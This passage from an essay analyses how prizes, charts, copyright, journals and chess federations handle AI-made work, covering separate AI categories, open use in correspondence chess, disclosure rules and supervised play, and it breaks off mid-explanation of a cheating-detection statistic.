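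Copyright can protect a human-written lyric without protecting the AI-generated tune, so nobody has to decide whether the whole song is "mainly" human. The Copyright Office still has to separate human material from generated material, and it mostly relies on applicants to disclose any AI-generated material that is more than trivial. Their claims can also be tested after registration. If a copyright owner sues somebody for copying, the defendant has a strong reason to show that AI made the part in question. The court can order the owner to hand over files and answer questions under oath, which a chart compiler cannot do.

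### Four recordings

The table applies these rules to four invented recordings to show how their results differ on the same facts. In each case, everyone tells the truth and anyone who uses AI gives it only prompts.

| Recording | Australian chart | Grammy for songwriting | US copyright |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person writes, sings and plays everything, and AI cleans up the vocals | Eligible | Eligible | Covers the song and the recording |
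| A person writes the song, sings lead and plays guitar, and AI adds backing vocals and strings | Eligible as AI-Assisted | Eligible | Covers everything except the AI parts |
| AI writes the words and tune, and a band performs them | Unclear, because ARIA does not say whether a human must write the song | Ineligible | Covers the band's recorded performance but not the song |
| A person writes the lyrics, and AI generates the tune, voice and instruments | Ineligible | Depends on whether lyrics are "most" of a song | Covers the lyrics |

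The cleaned-up vocals are an easy case, and so are the strings unless they play the part of the song that everyone remembers. The lyricist would run a real risk of being caught by hiding the generated tune and voice, because they give a detector plenty of audio to analyze.

The band faces much less risk. Everything on its recording is a human performance, so a detector should find nothing, and the July labels would not apply even if the band disclosed everything. A publisher could take advantage of this by releasing a hundred generated songs, seeing which one people liked, and hiring a singer and musicians to re-record it. ARIA treats such a version as a new recording, which can enter the chart on its own merits but without the original's chart history. If ARIA's test covers only the performance, the publisher could do this openly.

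The lyricist might also reach the chart without hiding the use of AI. ARIA's examples of AI-assisted music include tools that turn one voice into another, or a voice into an instrument, as long as they work from a human performance. The lyricist could compose a tune, sing it badly, hum the guitar part and use software to replace both. ARIA might decide that this was more than the "minor" use it allows. If ARIA accepted the recording, the song could be eligible for the chart while an identical one made from a prompt was not.

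## Separate categories for AI, and games that let everyone use it

A threshold rule requires someone to decide how much AI is too much. Organisers can try to avoid that decision by giving AI work its own division, or by letting everyone use AI and judging all the entries together. People often confuse these two policies because both welcome AI. With a separate AI division, organisers still have to work out which entries belong in the human one. If everyone can use AI, they don't have to separate the entries, but winning no longer shows what a person can do alone.

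### A real flamingo in the AI category

In 2024 the photographer Miles Astray entered a real picture in the AI category of the 1839 Awards, an international photography competition. It showed a flamingo scratching its belly, its neck tucked away so that it looked headless. Astray (2024) recounts in *I won an AI image award with a real photo* that the picture won the public vote and was among the jury's winners. The jury included people from the New York Times, Getty Images and Christie's. When Astray revealed that the picture was real, the organisers disqualified it out of fairness to those who had entered AI images.

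Astray thinks the judges missed it because they had no reason to expect a real photograph. If so, judges treat a division's name as evidence of what is in it, and judging by eye protects an AI division no better than a human one. The organisers could have asked finalists for their prompts and the generator's original files, much as other contests ask photographers for raw files. But Astray was an unusual entrant who wanted people to find out.

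World Press Photo tried a narrower approach in late 2023, when it decided to allow generative AI in its contest's Open Format category. Many winners in that category had already laid graphics and text over their pictures. A photograph taken with a lens still had to be "the source and central part of the work", and entrants had to declare how far they had used AI. The other categories continued to exclude generated images. Photographers objected, and the organisation soon withdrew the permission.

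This failure arose because readers rely on World Press Photo's name, and few of them know which category a winning picture came from. Weak enforcement does not explain it, since the contest had promised to check every Open Format entry in addition to its usual examination of original files. An AI division can weaken readers' trust in the human divisions even if every entry is in the correct category.

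### Why cheat when you can compete fairly?

In Digital Camera World's *I think every photo contest should have an AI prize*, Tom May argues that an AI category would remove the incentive to sneak AI images into other categories. That depends on how much entrants value the AI category.

Suppose someone with an AI image cares only about the expected reward. Let H be what they can expect from the human class if nobody catches them, and A what they can expect from the AI class. If q is the chance of getting caught in the human class and F is the penalty, they will enter it when:

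(1 − q)H − qF > A

If H is $10,000, A is $2,000 and F is $5,000, cheating pays until q passes $8,000 / $15,000, or about 53%. In general, the organisers need to catch at least (H − A) / (H + F) of the cheats. The table shows how this minimum changes with the AI reward and the penalty when the human class is worth $10,000.

| Expected reward in the AI class | Penalty | Chance of getting caught needed to deter cheating |
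|---|---|---|
| None, because there is no AI class | $5,000 | 67% |
| $2,000 | $5,000 | 53% |
| $8,000 | $5,000 | 13% |
| $2,000 | $50,000 | 13% |

May is partly right, since adding a modest AI class lowers the detection rate the organisers need from 67% to 53%. But 53% is still hard to reach. ICML's hidden phrases caught perhaps one offender in six, which would be enough only in the last two rows.

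Organisers can raise the prize for the AI category, but they can't make the public admire its winners. The expected reward for each entry also falls as the category fills up, which can happen quickly because one person can generate a hundred images in an afternoon. Heavier penalties for passing off AI work as human also work, but they do more harm to people who are wrongly accused.

The model leaves out conscience. Someone who would never lie about their work may enter the AI class for a small reward, or for fun. Having that class helps these people, because under a ban they could not compete at all.

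### A prize for novels and a conference for papers

On 21 October 2026, three French technology entrepreneurs launched the Prix Pascal, a prize for unpublished French-language fiction "co-written with an artificial intelligence". It had no jury and no declared prize money, according to The Straits Times' *New literary prize launched for books ‘written with AI’* (2026). Submissions closed on 30 November, and the organisers plan to name a winner in mid-December.

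The same day, the Canadian publisher of Thélyson Orélien, whose novel the Goncourt jury had dropped, said it had "confirmed" that he used AI in writing it. His case shows how little a new prize can do to draw AI work away from the old ones. The Goncourt pays its winner only ten euros, but the winning novel can sell hundreds of thousands of copies, and Orélien's book had already won the FNAC prize. An author willing to deceive a jury has little reason to give up that chance for an unknown prize. The Prix Pascal might still attract good books by writers who are willing to say how they work, and its value would grow if readers bought them.

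Agents4Science, an online research conference that Stanford researchers organised in October 2025, required every paper to have an AI system as its first author, and AI systems also reviewed the submissions. Human co-authors had to declare how much of the work AI had done at each stage. Such a venue lets researchers report openly what AI can do, but someone with an excellent AI-written paper may help their career more by publishing it under their own name in an established journal.

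It also gives people a reason to overstate the AI's share of the work. A company that sells research software benefits if people believe its system made a discovery unaided, so it might play down the weeks its staff spent choosing the problem and correcting mistakes. Unlike Astray, it would not reveal the truth afterwards. A conference for AI authors therefore needs logs of the system's work as much as a prize for human writers needs their drafts.

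### Machines that compete under their own names

In 2025 OpenAI and Google also each announced AI results on problems from both the International Mathematical Olympiad and the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, while the students kept their own rankings and medals.

These companies have no reason to enter the human class. They want publicity, which they get only if everyone knows their software solved the problems. A medal under a teenager's name would be worth almost nothing to them, so A is larger than H and they do better by being honest even if the chance of getting caught is zero. Students also don't lose any places to machines.

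Some checking is still necessary, because a company might exaggerate how little help its system had. The contest's own markers can grade the answers, and an independent observer can watch the system run within the time limit. But letting companies enter AI systems openly does not stop a student from secretly using the same software. The contests can keep AI-assisted work out of their human rankings only because students work under supervision.

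### One prize for everybody

The University of California, Santa Barbara, tried the second policy in 2024 with a student short-story competition that accepted human work, AI work and mixtures of the two for a single $700 prize. Entrants had to document how they had written their stories, but the judges saw this documentation only after choosing a winner. Park (2026), the head judge, reports in *Creative Writing and AI* that 16 of the 41 stories were written by humans, 4 were entirely AI-generated and 21 were collaborations.

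The winning story was a collaboration. Rachel Chang drafted it in a mixture of Chinese and English, had Anthropic's Claude translate it, and revised the result. This is weak evidence that collaboration produces better stories, because more than half the entries were collaborations and one of them would have won about half the time by chance. All four AI-only stories finished in the middle of the ranking, though they were written by models from early 2024, which were much weaker than today's.

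The judges could not tell the three kinds apart. Before opening the files, all three judges felt certain that one oddly worded story about a fish involved a great deal of AI, but a student had written it without any. That mistake could have led to an accusation in a contest that banned AI, but it did the student no harm here. Nobody had a reason to lie in the files because every answer was equally eligible. The competition also attracted many first-time writers. Park thinks some of them might never have tried to write a story if they hadn't had the tools.

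### Advanced Chess

Chess has the longest history of letting every player use a computer. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, the world champion Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where both men could consult a computer during the games. Kasparov called the format Advanced Chess. He had beaten Topalov 4–0 in rapid games a month earlier, but the match with computers ended 3–3. Kasparov attributed the draw to the computers cancelling out his advantage in calculating tactics.

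For some years the person still mattered in games that allowed computers. In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament that admitted any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs running three computers won it against opponents including grandmasters with their own machines. Kasparov credited the amateurs' skill in directing the computers and comparing their answers. People now contributed by managing the programs rather than finding moves themselves, and this helped only as long as the programs made mistakes that a person could spot.

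### Correspondence chess with engines

Correspondence chess players send each other moves over months or years, now mostly through a website, and nobody can watch them choose those moves. The International Correspondence Chess Federation lets them consult chess programs, called engines, as well as books, databases and endgame tablebases, which give the correct result of every position with seven or fewer pieces. The ICCF (2026) rules still require that players "must decide their own moves". In individual events, they may not discuss a game in progress with another person.

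So a player may ask an engine for the best move but may not ask a friend. The ban on asking friends is as hard to enforce as a ban on engines would be, but players gain very little by breaking it because engines are so much stronger than people. The requirement that players decide their own moves is easy to satisfy, since someone who accepts the engine's first suggestion every time has arguably decided to do so.

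A rule introduced in 2026 requires every rated event to allow computers, so a national federation cannot hold a rated tournament for unaided humans. This makes sense for ratings, because a human-only tournament played from home would reward players who secretly used an engine.

Letting correspondence chess players use AI solved the enforcement problem completely, but it made the games much harder to win. Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship in 1968 with 14 points out of 16 (Silver, 2022, *Jon Edwards wins the 32nd World Correspondence Championship*). Later winners scored less (ICCF, *World Championship 24 Final* and *World Championship 29 Final*), and the decline has continued.

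| World championship final | Winner's score out of 16 | Games the winner won |
|---|---|---|
| 5th (ended 1968) | 14 | 12 |
| 24th | 11 | 6 |
| 29th | 9.5 | 3 |
| 32nd (ended 2022) | 9 | 2 |
| 33rd (ended 2025) | 8.5, shared by ten players | 1 |

In the 32nd final, 119 of the 136 games were draws, or 87.5%. According to the forum post *32nd ICCF WC statistics*, one player lost 13 of the 17 decisive games, and without his games the share of draws rises to 97% (116 of 120). According to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), he seems to have forfeited nearly all his games in satisfactory positions. The champion, Jon Edwards of the United States, got one of his two wins from that player and the other from an opponent's clerical error. The Spectator's columnist found only one ordinary win in the rest of the tournament.

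*Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) records 126 draws, or 93% of games, and ten wins in the 33rd final. All ten wins resulted from the sudden death of Aleksandr Dronov, who had won the 29th final. The ten opponents who gained these wins shared the title. The other six had drawn with him, so they finished half a point behind without losing a game.

According to *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2026), players in the 34th final had finished 54% of their games by August 2026, all of them draws. The share of draws may fall as more games finish, because players tend to agree to early draws in dull positions and play on in those they hope to win.

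Draws are common below the top level too. In one qualifying group on the ICCF website, six players rated from 1938 to 2410 drew every game against each other and tied for first place. In ordinary chess, a gap that wide should produce a one-sided game. The lowest rating was still provisional, so the true gap may have been smaller, but a rating gap clearly matters much less when both players have the same engine.

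### Trying to bring back winners

The federation, ICCF, had a discussion of "Draws in Modern CC" on its congress agenda about fifteen years ago. It now requires a plus score, meaning more wins than losses, for most promotions, prizes and event titles. As worded, the rule would leave a world championship without a champion if every game were drawn.

Under another new rule, a dead player's unfinished games go to adjudicators in most cases, instead of being awarded to the opponents. If both rules had applied to the 33rd final, and the adjudicators had judged all ten unfinished games drawn, nobody would have won the title.

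ICCF normally breaks ties by counting wins, which doesn't help when every game is drawn. Organisers can now choose a "prediction criterion" instead. During an agreed part of the game, players must submit a guess at the opponent's reply with each move, and commit to their own next move if the guess is right. They earn a point for each correct guess. If the game is drawn, the player with more of these points gets a tie-break point, or Black does if they are equal. *Nachrichten vom Weltfernschachverband*, a news page of the German correspondence chess federation (BdF), lists an open tournament that uses the system.

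This will separate players who draw all their games, but it measures a different skill. The easiest way to predict an opponent who follows an engine is to run the same engine. A player can avoid being predicted by choosing a slightly less obvious move that is just as safe, which at least gives players a reason to make some of their own decisions.

A third idea is to start games from positions in which one side already has an advantage. The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), a tournament between chess programs, does this to avoid too many draws. ICCF's *Unbalanced Openings Test Tournament 1 Section B* describes an unrated trial that began in September 2025, with openings chosen by TCEC and two groups of seven players rated over 2500. In the forum thread *ICCF tries to value draws* (Uski, 2025), Harvey Williamson, a grandmaster in the trial, welcomed a tournament "where 99% of the games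 will not be draws".

More decisive games may not produce clearer winners. The players in each group meet twice. If each pair plays the same opening once from each side, as engines do in TCEC, and the advantage is large enough to win, each player wins once and they finish level. The organisers need openings so close to the line between a win and a draw that the better player can win from the stronger side and draw from the weaker one. Such openings will become harder to find as engines improve, because two players with near-perfect engines will reach the correct result every time.

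ICCF has also added a world championship in Chess 960, in which the pieces on the back row start in one of 960 arrangements. Players can rely less on prepared openings, but they can still use engines.

### What the players still contribute

In *Human Champion of Computer Chess*, Edwards (2023) denies that the best computers simply prevailed in his championship. He calls his new opening moves and long-term manoeuvres "computer checked but human inspired and directed". He writes that engines fall short in positions with a fixed structure, where a plan may take dozens of moves to have any effect.

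His older games support him. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) describes a game in which the engines of the time recommended a line that left White a pawn ahead in an endgame White could not win, because the defender could build a blockade. Edwards found a different rook move that led to a winning endgame, and he won. Before a 2017 tournament, he prepared another winning idea by studying a position where the right move seemed, at first glance, to lose a piece.

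The evidence from after much stronger neural-network engines arrived is less encouraging. Edwards's main example of what humans can still do is a game from the 32nd final in which he spent 37 moves inducing his opponent to advance one pawn. He believed he could force the next advance too, but it would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50. He tried something else and drew. Edwards credits his title to "considerable fortune", and Silver thinks technical issues decided it more than pure skill.

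Even if some players are still better than others, a tournament may be too short to show it. Suppose the strongest player in the world wins 3% of their games and never loses. That is nearly twice the rate at which players won in the 32nd final, excluding the games of the man who forfeited. The chance that this player wins none of 16 games is 0.97^16, or 61%, so they would usually finish level with everyone else who avoided a mistake.

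### Whether the category survived

Many people still want to play. Tani reports that 221 players started the championship's preliminary round in 2026, up from 180 in 2025. But the 34th final began with 15 players because the organisers could not find 17 qualified players willing to take part. Tani has postponed the next final to 2027 in the hope of finding enough. Tournaments where players can qualify for titles such as grandmaster attracted 1,000 entrants in 2025, down from 1,086 the year before. One ICCF officer estimates its market at no more than a few thousand people worldwide.

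Titles have meanwhile become more common. ICCF awarded 841 in the 14 months to May 2026, or about 60 a month, up from 462 in the previous 12 months, or about 39 a month (Frerichs, 2026, *Report of the Qualifications Commissioner*). A player earns credit towards a title by scoring at least as well as someone with the title's minimum rating would be expected to, and can do this by drawing every game against a strong enough field. This may explain part of the increase, though entries to the higher classes of title tournament also rose sharply in 2024.

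Correspondence chess survived as a pastime, and its players don't face the suspicion of engine use that troubles ordinary chess. But the title of world champion now mainly reflects patience, preparation, good hardware and care in entering moves. Those are real accomplishments, and ICCF is open about how its players achieve them, so nobody is deceived. Anyone who wants to know how well a person plays chess has to look at another kind of tournament.

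Draws at least made the change visible. If a literary prize let everyone use AI and the entries became equally good, the jury would still choose a winner every year, and readers might not notice that the choice had become nearly random.

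## Asking people to declare AI use

Most leading scientific journals let researchers use AI if they disclose it. This rule seems well suited to science, because readers can accept AI help if they know where to look for its mistakes. It also spares editors from deciding how much AI is too much. But it works only if authors tell the truth, because editors usually can't detect AI use.

### How journals settled on disclosure

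Within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, some researchers had listed chatbots as co-authors. Editorials objected that a tool cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for a paper (Cokyasar, 2026, *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants*). In 2023 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) and the Committee on Publication Ethics took the same position and told authors to declare their use of AI. The ICMJE expanded its guidance in January 2026. Its *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* tells authors to disclose which tool they used and for what purpose.

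Most other journals made the same choice. In a study published in PNAS in February 2026, He and Bu looked up the policies of 5,114 journals from the top-ranked quarter of their fields. In January 2025, 3,556 of them required disclosure, and the researchers found no policy on authors' AI use at another 1,529. Only 27 banned AI, and 2 allowed it without a declaration. By October, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure.

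### 76 declarations in 75,000 papers

He and Bu had one AI model sort the policies into these four groups and a second check the results. People settled the disagreements. They then estimated how much AI text each group of journals had published between January 2021 and June 2025. AI text grew about as fast in journals with a policy as in those without one, and the difference was not statistically significant.

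This is weak evidence against disclosure rules, because nearly all of the policies allow AI for writing and editing, so there was little reason to expect them to reduce its use. The number of declarations is a better test, and the rules did much worse on it. Among 75,172 full texts published since 2023, He and Bu found 76 that declared AI help with writing, or about 0.1%. The rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in the first three months of 2025. They estimated that in those three months, about 40 papers showed statistical signs of AI for every one that disclosed it.

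Two-thirds of the declarations appeared in journals with an AI policy, and about 70% of the journals had one. Unless those journals published an unusually small share of the papers, their authors were no more likely than others to declare AI use.

He and Bu could not compare each journal before and after it adopted its policy, because they did not know the adoption dates. Some policies may have been too new to affect published papers. Some of the undeclared AI use may have been light polishing, which some journals exempt from disclosure. The full texts they could download came disproportionately from open-access publishers.

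Measured disclosure rates depend heavily on which publishers a study covers. Cokyasar examined 12,866 engineering articles, including many from subscription journals, and weighted them to represent the field. About 1.1% of articles from 2024 and 3.7% of those from 2025 disclosed AI help with the text. The 2025 figure was 7.0% at Elsevier and 1.3% at all other publishers combined. Elsevier asks authors to put a separate AI declaration in the manuscript, and Cokyasar concludes that the overall share largely reflects where publishers ask for one.

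### Asking on the submission form

Some medical publishers ask everyone who submits a manuscript whether they used AI. BMJ Group made answering compulsory in April 2024. AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues report in *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions* that over the next few months, authors declared AI use in 1,431 of 25,114 submissions, or 5.7%. Most of these authors had used AI to improve their writing.

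The JAMA Network, which publishes the journal of the American Medical Association and a dozen others, has asked authors to declare AI use since 2023. Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, in *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, found declarations in 2.7% of 82,829 manuscripts. The monthly rate rose from 1.6% to 4.2% by May 2025. Their later letter in JAMA reported an overall share of 3.3%.

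These figures are far above He and Bu's 0.1%, but they come from different fields and include manuscripts that editors later rejected. JAMA Network Open allows a closer comparison. Authors declared AI use on the form for 4.1% of submissions to the journal. Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, searched the acknowledgments of 7,251 articles it published from January 2022 to March 2025 and found that 15, or 0.2%, declared AI help with the writing. The gap is partly due to their counting only writing help and including articles from before ChatGPT. Editors may also have rejected a larger share of the manuscripts that declared AI use. These differences probably do not explain all of the twentyfold gap.

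A direct question probably gets more declarations for several reasons. Authors who used AI may leave it out of the acknowledgments because they forgot or thought it too trivial to mention, but if they answer "no" on a form, they are making a false statement to an editor. The form also reminds authors that they have to declare AI use and gives them a place to do it, and their answer need not be published. None of these studies separates the effects.

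Disclosure forms seem to miss most AI use. The American Association for Cancer Research ran a detector on the abstracts submitted to its ten journals in 2024 and found AI text in 23% of them (Evanko and Di Natale, *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*). Fewer than a quarter of authors disclosed their AI use, although the publisher required it, according to a Nature article excerpted by Price (2025) in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*.

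Yet authors' declarations can contain information that no detector could supply. *AI and the research assistant* (2026), a study of economics working papers, found that only about one in eight papers with AI-like prose disclosed AI use, but also that only about one in seven papers that disclosed AI use had AI-like prose. Most of the economists who disclosed AI use described using it on their data or code, which leaves no trace in the writing.

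### ICLR threatens to reject papers

In August 2025 the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the largest AI research conferences, told authors to declare any use of a language model, both in the paper and on the submission form. It warned that it could reject papers that broke the rule. In November, amid complaints about AI-generated papers and reviews, ICLR promised to reject any paper whose authors had used AI extensively without declaring it. It would use detectors to choose papers for closer inspection, but would act only if the senior researchers overseeing the reviews found concrete evidence, such as invented references.

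*Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) found a disclosure statement in 64% of the 19,525 submissions, a far higher rate than at any of the journals. Nearly all the statements mentioned editing the text, but only 2.1% mentioned generating synthetic data. Ninety-five papers contained the same three-paragraph statement, word for word, and shared authorship did not explain the repetition. The detector Pangram flagged that statement as AI-generated.

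ICLR (2026) later reported that it had rejected 779 submissions without full review, for all reasons combined, but did not say how many of them had concealed AI use. It had enforced its AI rules for authors largely by searching papers for references to nonexistent publications. At least three people checked each suspect paper, and ICLR rejected every paper in which they confirmed such a reference.

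ICLR had adopted a rule about how papers were written, but it mostly enforced a rule about what they contained. An author who declared AI use was therefore rejected for overlooking an invented reference, while one who concealed AI use but checked the references was probably safe.

### Why an author might stay silent

The case against disclosure rules is that declaring AI use puts authors at a disadvantage, editors rarely catch those who don't declare it, and the duty is vague enough that many authors think it doesn't apply to them.

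Suppose a paper has a 30% chance of acceptance and declaring AI use would reduce it to 27%. An author who cares only about getting the paper accepted will stay silent unless the chance of being caught and rejected is above 10%, because 30% × (1 − 0.1) is 27%. In general, such authors will declare only if the chance of being caught is greater than the proportion by which declaring reduces their chance of acceptance. A slight stigma can therefore keep them silent if journals catch almost nobody, though a small risk of being caught is enough to make them declare when there is no stigma.

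### What a declaration costs

People tend to trust others less after learning that they used AI. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises 13 preregistered experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosure reduced trust, whether or not participants already suspected AI use. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (Mirończuk, 2026) describes another experiment, in which 402 Americans trusted a researcher who delegated work to a language model less than one who delegated it to a PhD student. These participants were not scientists, and nobody told them whether the researcher had checked the model's work.

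Expert readers may be more forgiving. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) asked 69 people with machine-learning expertise to rate research abstracts written by a person, edited by a small AI model, or generated by the model. They rated the edited abstracts highest and the generated ones lowest. The researchers told some participants how each abstract was produced and left the others to guess. According to *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026), those who knew rated all three kinds higher. A declaration may therefore help an author whose readers would otherwise be suspicious, though rating an abstract is very different from deciding whether to accept a paper.

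Leysen and colleagues tested how declaring AI use affects ratings from AI reviewers, which conferences have begun to use alongside human ones. They took 150 papers submitted to ICLR's 2027 conference, changed only the statement about AI use, and collected 23,652 reviews from six AI systems. Declaring AI help with writing, code or research made no significant difference to any system's ratings, compared with a statement that the authors had used no AI. All six gave lower average ratings when the statement said that AI had done everything. Three also gave significantly lower ratings when it said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments under the authors' review. Leysen and colleagues know of no study that has tested whether such a statement changes a human reviewer's rating.

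Journals' own records do not fill this gap. The AACR's editors rejected manuscripts containing AI text before peer review more often than other manuscripts, and *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) found that papers with AI text tended to receive lower scores at ICLR in 2024 and 2025. But both results concern AI text found by a detector, whether or not the authors had declared it. The papers may have been weaker for other reasons. If reviewers were reacting to the prose itself, leaving AI use undeclared would not have protected the authors.

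It is thus well established that the general public penalizes people for declaring AI use, but unproven that reviewers do. The penalty also seems to grow with the AI's share of the work, so authors have the most reason to hide the uses that readers would most want to know about.

Fear of a penalty can keep people from declaring AI use even if reviewers are fair. Avi Staiman, who runs a company that helps academics publish, has trained more than 30,000 researchers to use AI. He writes in The Scholarly Kitchen that researchers don't report using AI mainly because they fear it will be held against them, since one hostile editor or reviewer can get a paper rejected. People are more candid when it is safe to admit AI use. In the anonymous survey by Kim and colleagues, more than a fifth of ICML reviewers working under a ban on AI admitted breaking it.

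### Whether anyone notices

Staiman adds that some authors stay silent about using AI because they know publishers don't check carefully. His company is also receiving more requests to remove signs of AI from manuscripts.

Publishers could detect much more undeclared AI use than they do. The AACR's detector flagged 40 of 18,467 abstracts submitted before ChatGPT, an error rate of 0.22%. In 2024 it flagged 2,749 of 11,959. At the same error rate, at most about 26 of those flags, or 1%, would be wrong. An editor could write to flagged authors who had declared nothing and ask whether they wanted to amend their answer. This would be much gentler than using a detector to enforce a ban, because the journal permits AI and an author flagged by mistake could simply say no.

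Staiman opposes buying detectors, partly because doing so signals to authors that AI help is forbidden. That is a real risk if a journal treats a flag as an accusation. Detectors would also miss disguised AI text and AI help in designing a study or analysing its data. An author who had used AI to interpret the results could rewrite the discussion by hand and would almost certainly not be detected.

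### What authors think they have to declare

Alex Glynn, a research-literacy specialist at the University of Louisville, says of failing to disclose AI use, "I would describe it as a lie," and compares it to hiding a conflict of interest (Bradford, *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*). But it is a lie only if the author knows there was something to declare, and Glynn himself criticises publishers for exempting "light editing" without saying where it ends.

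Mohapatra and Pruthi found that 35 of 65 leading computer science conferences had disclosure policies, most of them based on those of four professional societies. None of the four specified what details a statement should contain. The researchers then asked 109 computer scientists how necessary it was to declare AI use for each of 21 research tasks, from 1 (no need) to 5 (always necessary). The average rating was 4.02 for generating synthetic data, 3.54 for proposing hypotheses, 2.96 for writing or editing code, and 2.46 for finding relevant literature.

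Respondents' opinions on whether AI use needed to be disclosed varied widely, even for the same task. They thought disclosure was more necessary when a person had supervised the AI less closely. The respondents had chosen to take part, so they probably cared more about disclosure than most of their colleagues. If even they disagree, a rule that only requires people to "declare AI use" will get different answers from honest people who did the same thing.

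Some authors don't know what AI they used, since ordinary office software now has it built in, and others forget. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox, 2026) describes an experiment in which people who had written with AI were often wrong a week later about which ideas and sentences were their own.

According to *Author AI Disclosure*, the JAMA editors also suspect that authors differ on what they should disclose. Confusion is a less convincing explanation there because the JAMA form covers AI help with editing as well as with creating a manuscript, so an author who had a chatbot rewrite the introduction last week and answers "no" has probably understood the question.

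### Asking better questions

Defenders of disclosure can reply that most journals have barely tried it. These journals ask vague questions, often in a place authors overlook, and don't tell authors whether an honest answer will count against them.

For its 2027 conference, ICLR made the question much more specific. *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* lists common research tasks and requires authors to declare AI help with some of them, such as hypotheses, proofs and the interpretation of results. Declaring help with readability is only recommended. Every paper must include a section on AI use, and ICLR supplies a sample statement very similar to one that Mohapatra and Pruthi proposed. The list is still unclear in places. Authors must declare AI help to "implement methods" but only should declare help with software code, even though implementing a method often means writing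 code.

Leysen and colleagues read the statements in 160 of these submissions, and none reported using no AI. If the sample was representative, probably fewer than about 2% of all the papers reported no AI use. A year earlier, more than a third of submissions had contained no statement. In 24 of the 160, the authors said that AI had done research tasks, such as running experiments, largely on its own. Many authors will evidently admit to substantial AI use when a conference asks directly and permits it. But nobody checked the statements against what the authors had done, and some were vague. For example, "assist with writing this paper" could mean correcting punctuation or producing the argument.

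Forms can reduce this vagueness. Ahmetoglu and colleagues had 31 academics write a disclosure statement unaided and then with a form that took them through the possible uses of AI. With the form, the academics wrote more complete statements and felt no less comfortable with them. They were not submitting a real paper, however, so they did not risk rejection by being frank.

Making it safe to disclose AI use honestly is harder. According to RheumNow, the JAMA Network issued more detailed rules in August 2026, including a ban on AI-made clinical images outside formally disclosed research methods. Such a ban may be wise, but an author who has broken it will not admit it on a form. Even where every use is allowed, a reviewer who learns that AI ran the experiments may reasonably check them more carefully, and may then find a reason to reject the paper.

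A journal could hide declarations of AI use until reviewers had given their verdicts, as the student story competition in Santa Barbara did with its judges. But reviewers would then lose a warning that might help them find an AI's mistakes. Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest hiding only declarations of language help during review, partly because these can reveal that an author is not a native English speaker. This seems a good compromise, since reviewers need to know about AI use in data analysis much more than about help with grammar.

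As AI use becomes universal, readers will learn almost nothing from a bare declaration of it and will have to rely on the details. Mirończuk points out that even a detailed and truthful statement records what the AI did, but not whether the authors understand the resulting claims well enough to defend them. Two teams could both write that AI interpreted their results and that they reviewed its work, even if one spent a week repeating the analysis and the other spent ten minutes reading the summary.

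## Watching the work being done: chess halls and examination rooms

A declaration of AI use depends on the honesty of the person who makes it. If someone supervises the work, nobody has to rely on a declaration or guess from the result. Chess tournaments and examinations have long been supervised this way.

Chess also gives a rough idea of how much difference watching makes. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo and an international master, developed the statistical test that FIDE uses to look for cheating. In *Cheating Detection and Player Estimation* (2024), he estimates that between one in 5,000 and one in 10,000 players cheats in person, compared with between one in 50 and one in 200 online. That would make cheating 25 to 200 times as common online. Supervision may not explain the whole gap, since people playing at home have less to lose than people who have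 paid for travel and a hotel. Both estimates may also be too low, because careful cheats leave little trace.

### In the playing hall

In the Los Angeles Times' *A top expert on chess cheating explains* (2022), Regan said that ordinary code on a smartphone could beat any human player, including Magnus Carlsen, then the world champion. Organisers therefore concentrate on keeping electronics and messages away from the board.

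FIDE's *Fair Play Protection Measures* (2024) set three levels of protection. At the highest level, which covers world championships and events with prize funds above €100,000, organisers store players' phones, keep players apart from spectators, and check people at random and after games. Their equipment can include metal detectors, thermal cameras and non-linear scanners, which find electronic circuits even when a device is switched off.

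The Serbian Chess Federation's *Fair Play Measures World Amateur 2025* (2025) told players at one amateur world championship to expect scans that usually last no more than 30 seconds. The organisers also delayed the broadcast by 15 minutes, so that an accomplice watching from home would be analysing an old position. A cheat would then need someone in the hall to send out the moves. At the 2026 Candidates tournament, which decides the world champion's challenger, officials scanned the players before and after every round, according to World Chess.

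Most tournaments have much less protection. For now, FIDE requires its measures only at its world events and at events it helps to fund. It encourages other organisers to adopt them, and at the lowest level a single device from FIDE's list is enough. But results from all these tournaments count towards the same rating list, so someone who wants a higher rating, and doesn't care about winning a famous event, can cheat at a tournament that has no scanner.

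Some people in chess think the top events already go too far. ChessBase's *Malcolm Pein on Unfair Play* accepts the need for professional checks but objects to the sweeping powers of FIDE's fair play officials, given that there has been hardly any cheating at FIDE's events. But the low number of cases could mean that few people want to cheat, that the scanners deter them, or that they are cheating without being caught.

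### How Regan's test works

Strong players often find the best move without help, so a long run of good moves does not by itself prove cheating. Regan compares the number of good moves a player makes with the number he would expect from someone with that player's rating.

Regan has a chess engine evaluate the possible moves in each position, leaving out the openings that players know by heart. A formula combines these evaluations with the player's rating to estimate how likely the player is to choose each legal move. He fitted the formula to in-person games from 2010 to 2019. A match with the engine is weak evidence of cheating when one move is obviously best, because almost any master would play it, but stronger evidence when several moves look equally good to a person, because a match is then less likely.

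Adding up the probabilities of the engine's first choices gives the expected number of matches. The difference between this and the actual number, divided by the standard deviation (the typical size of chance variation), is the z-score:

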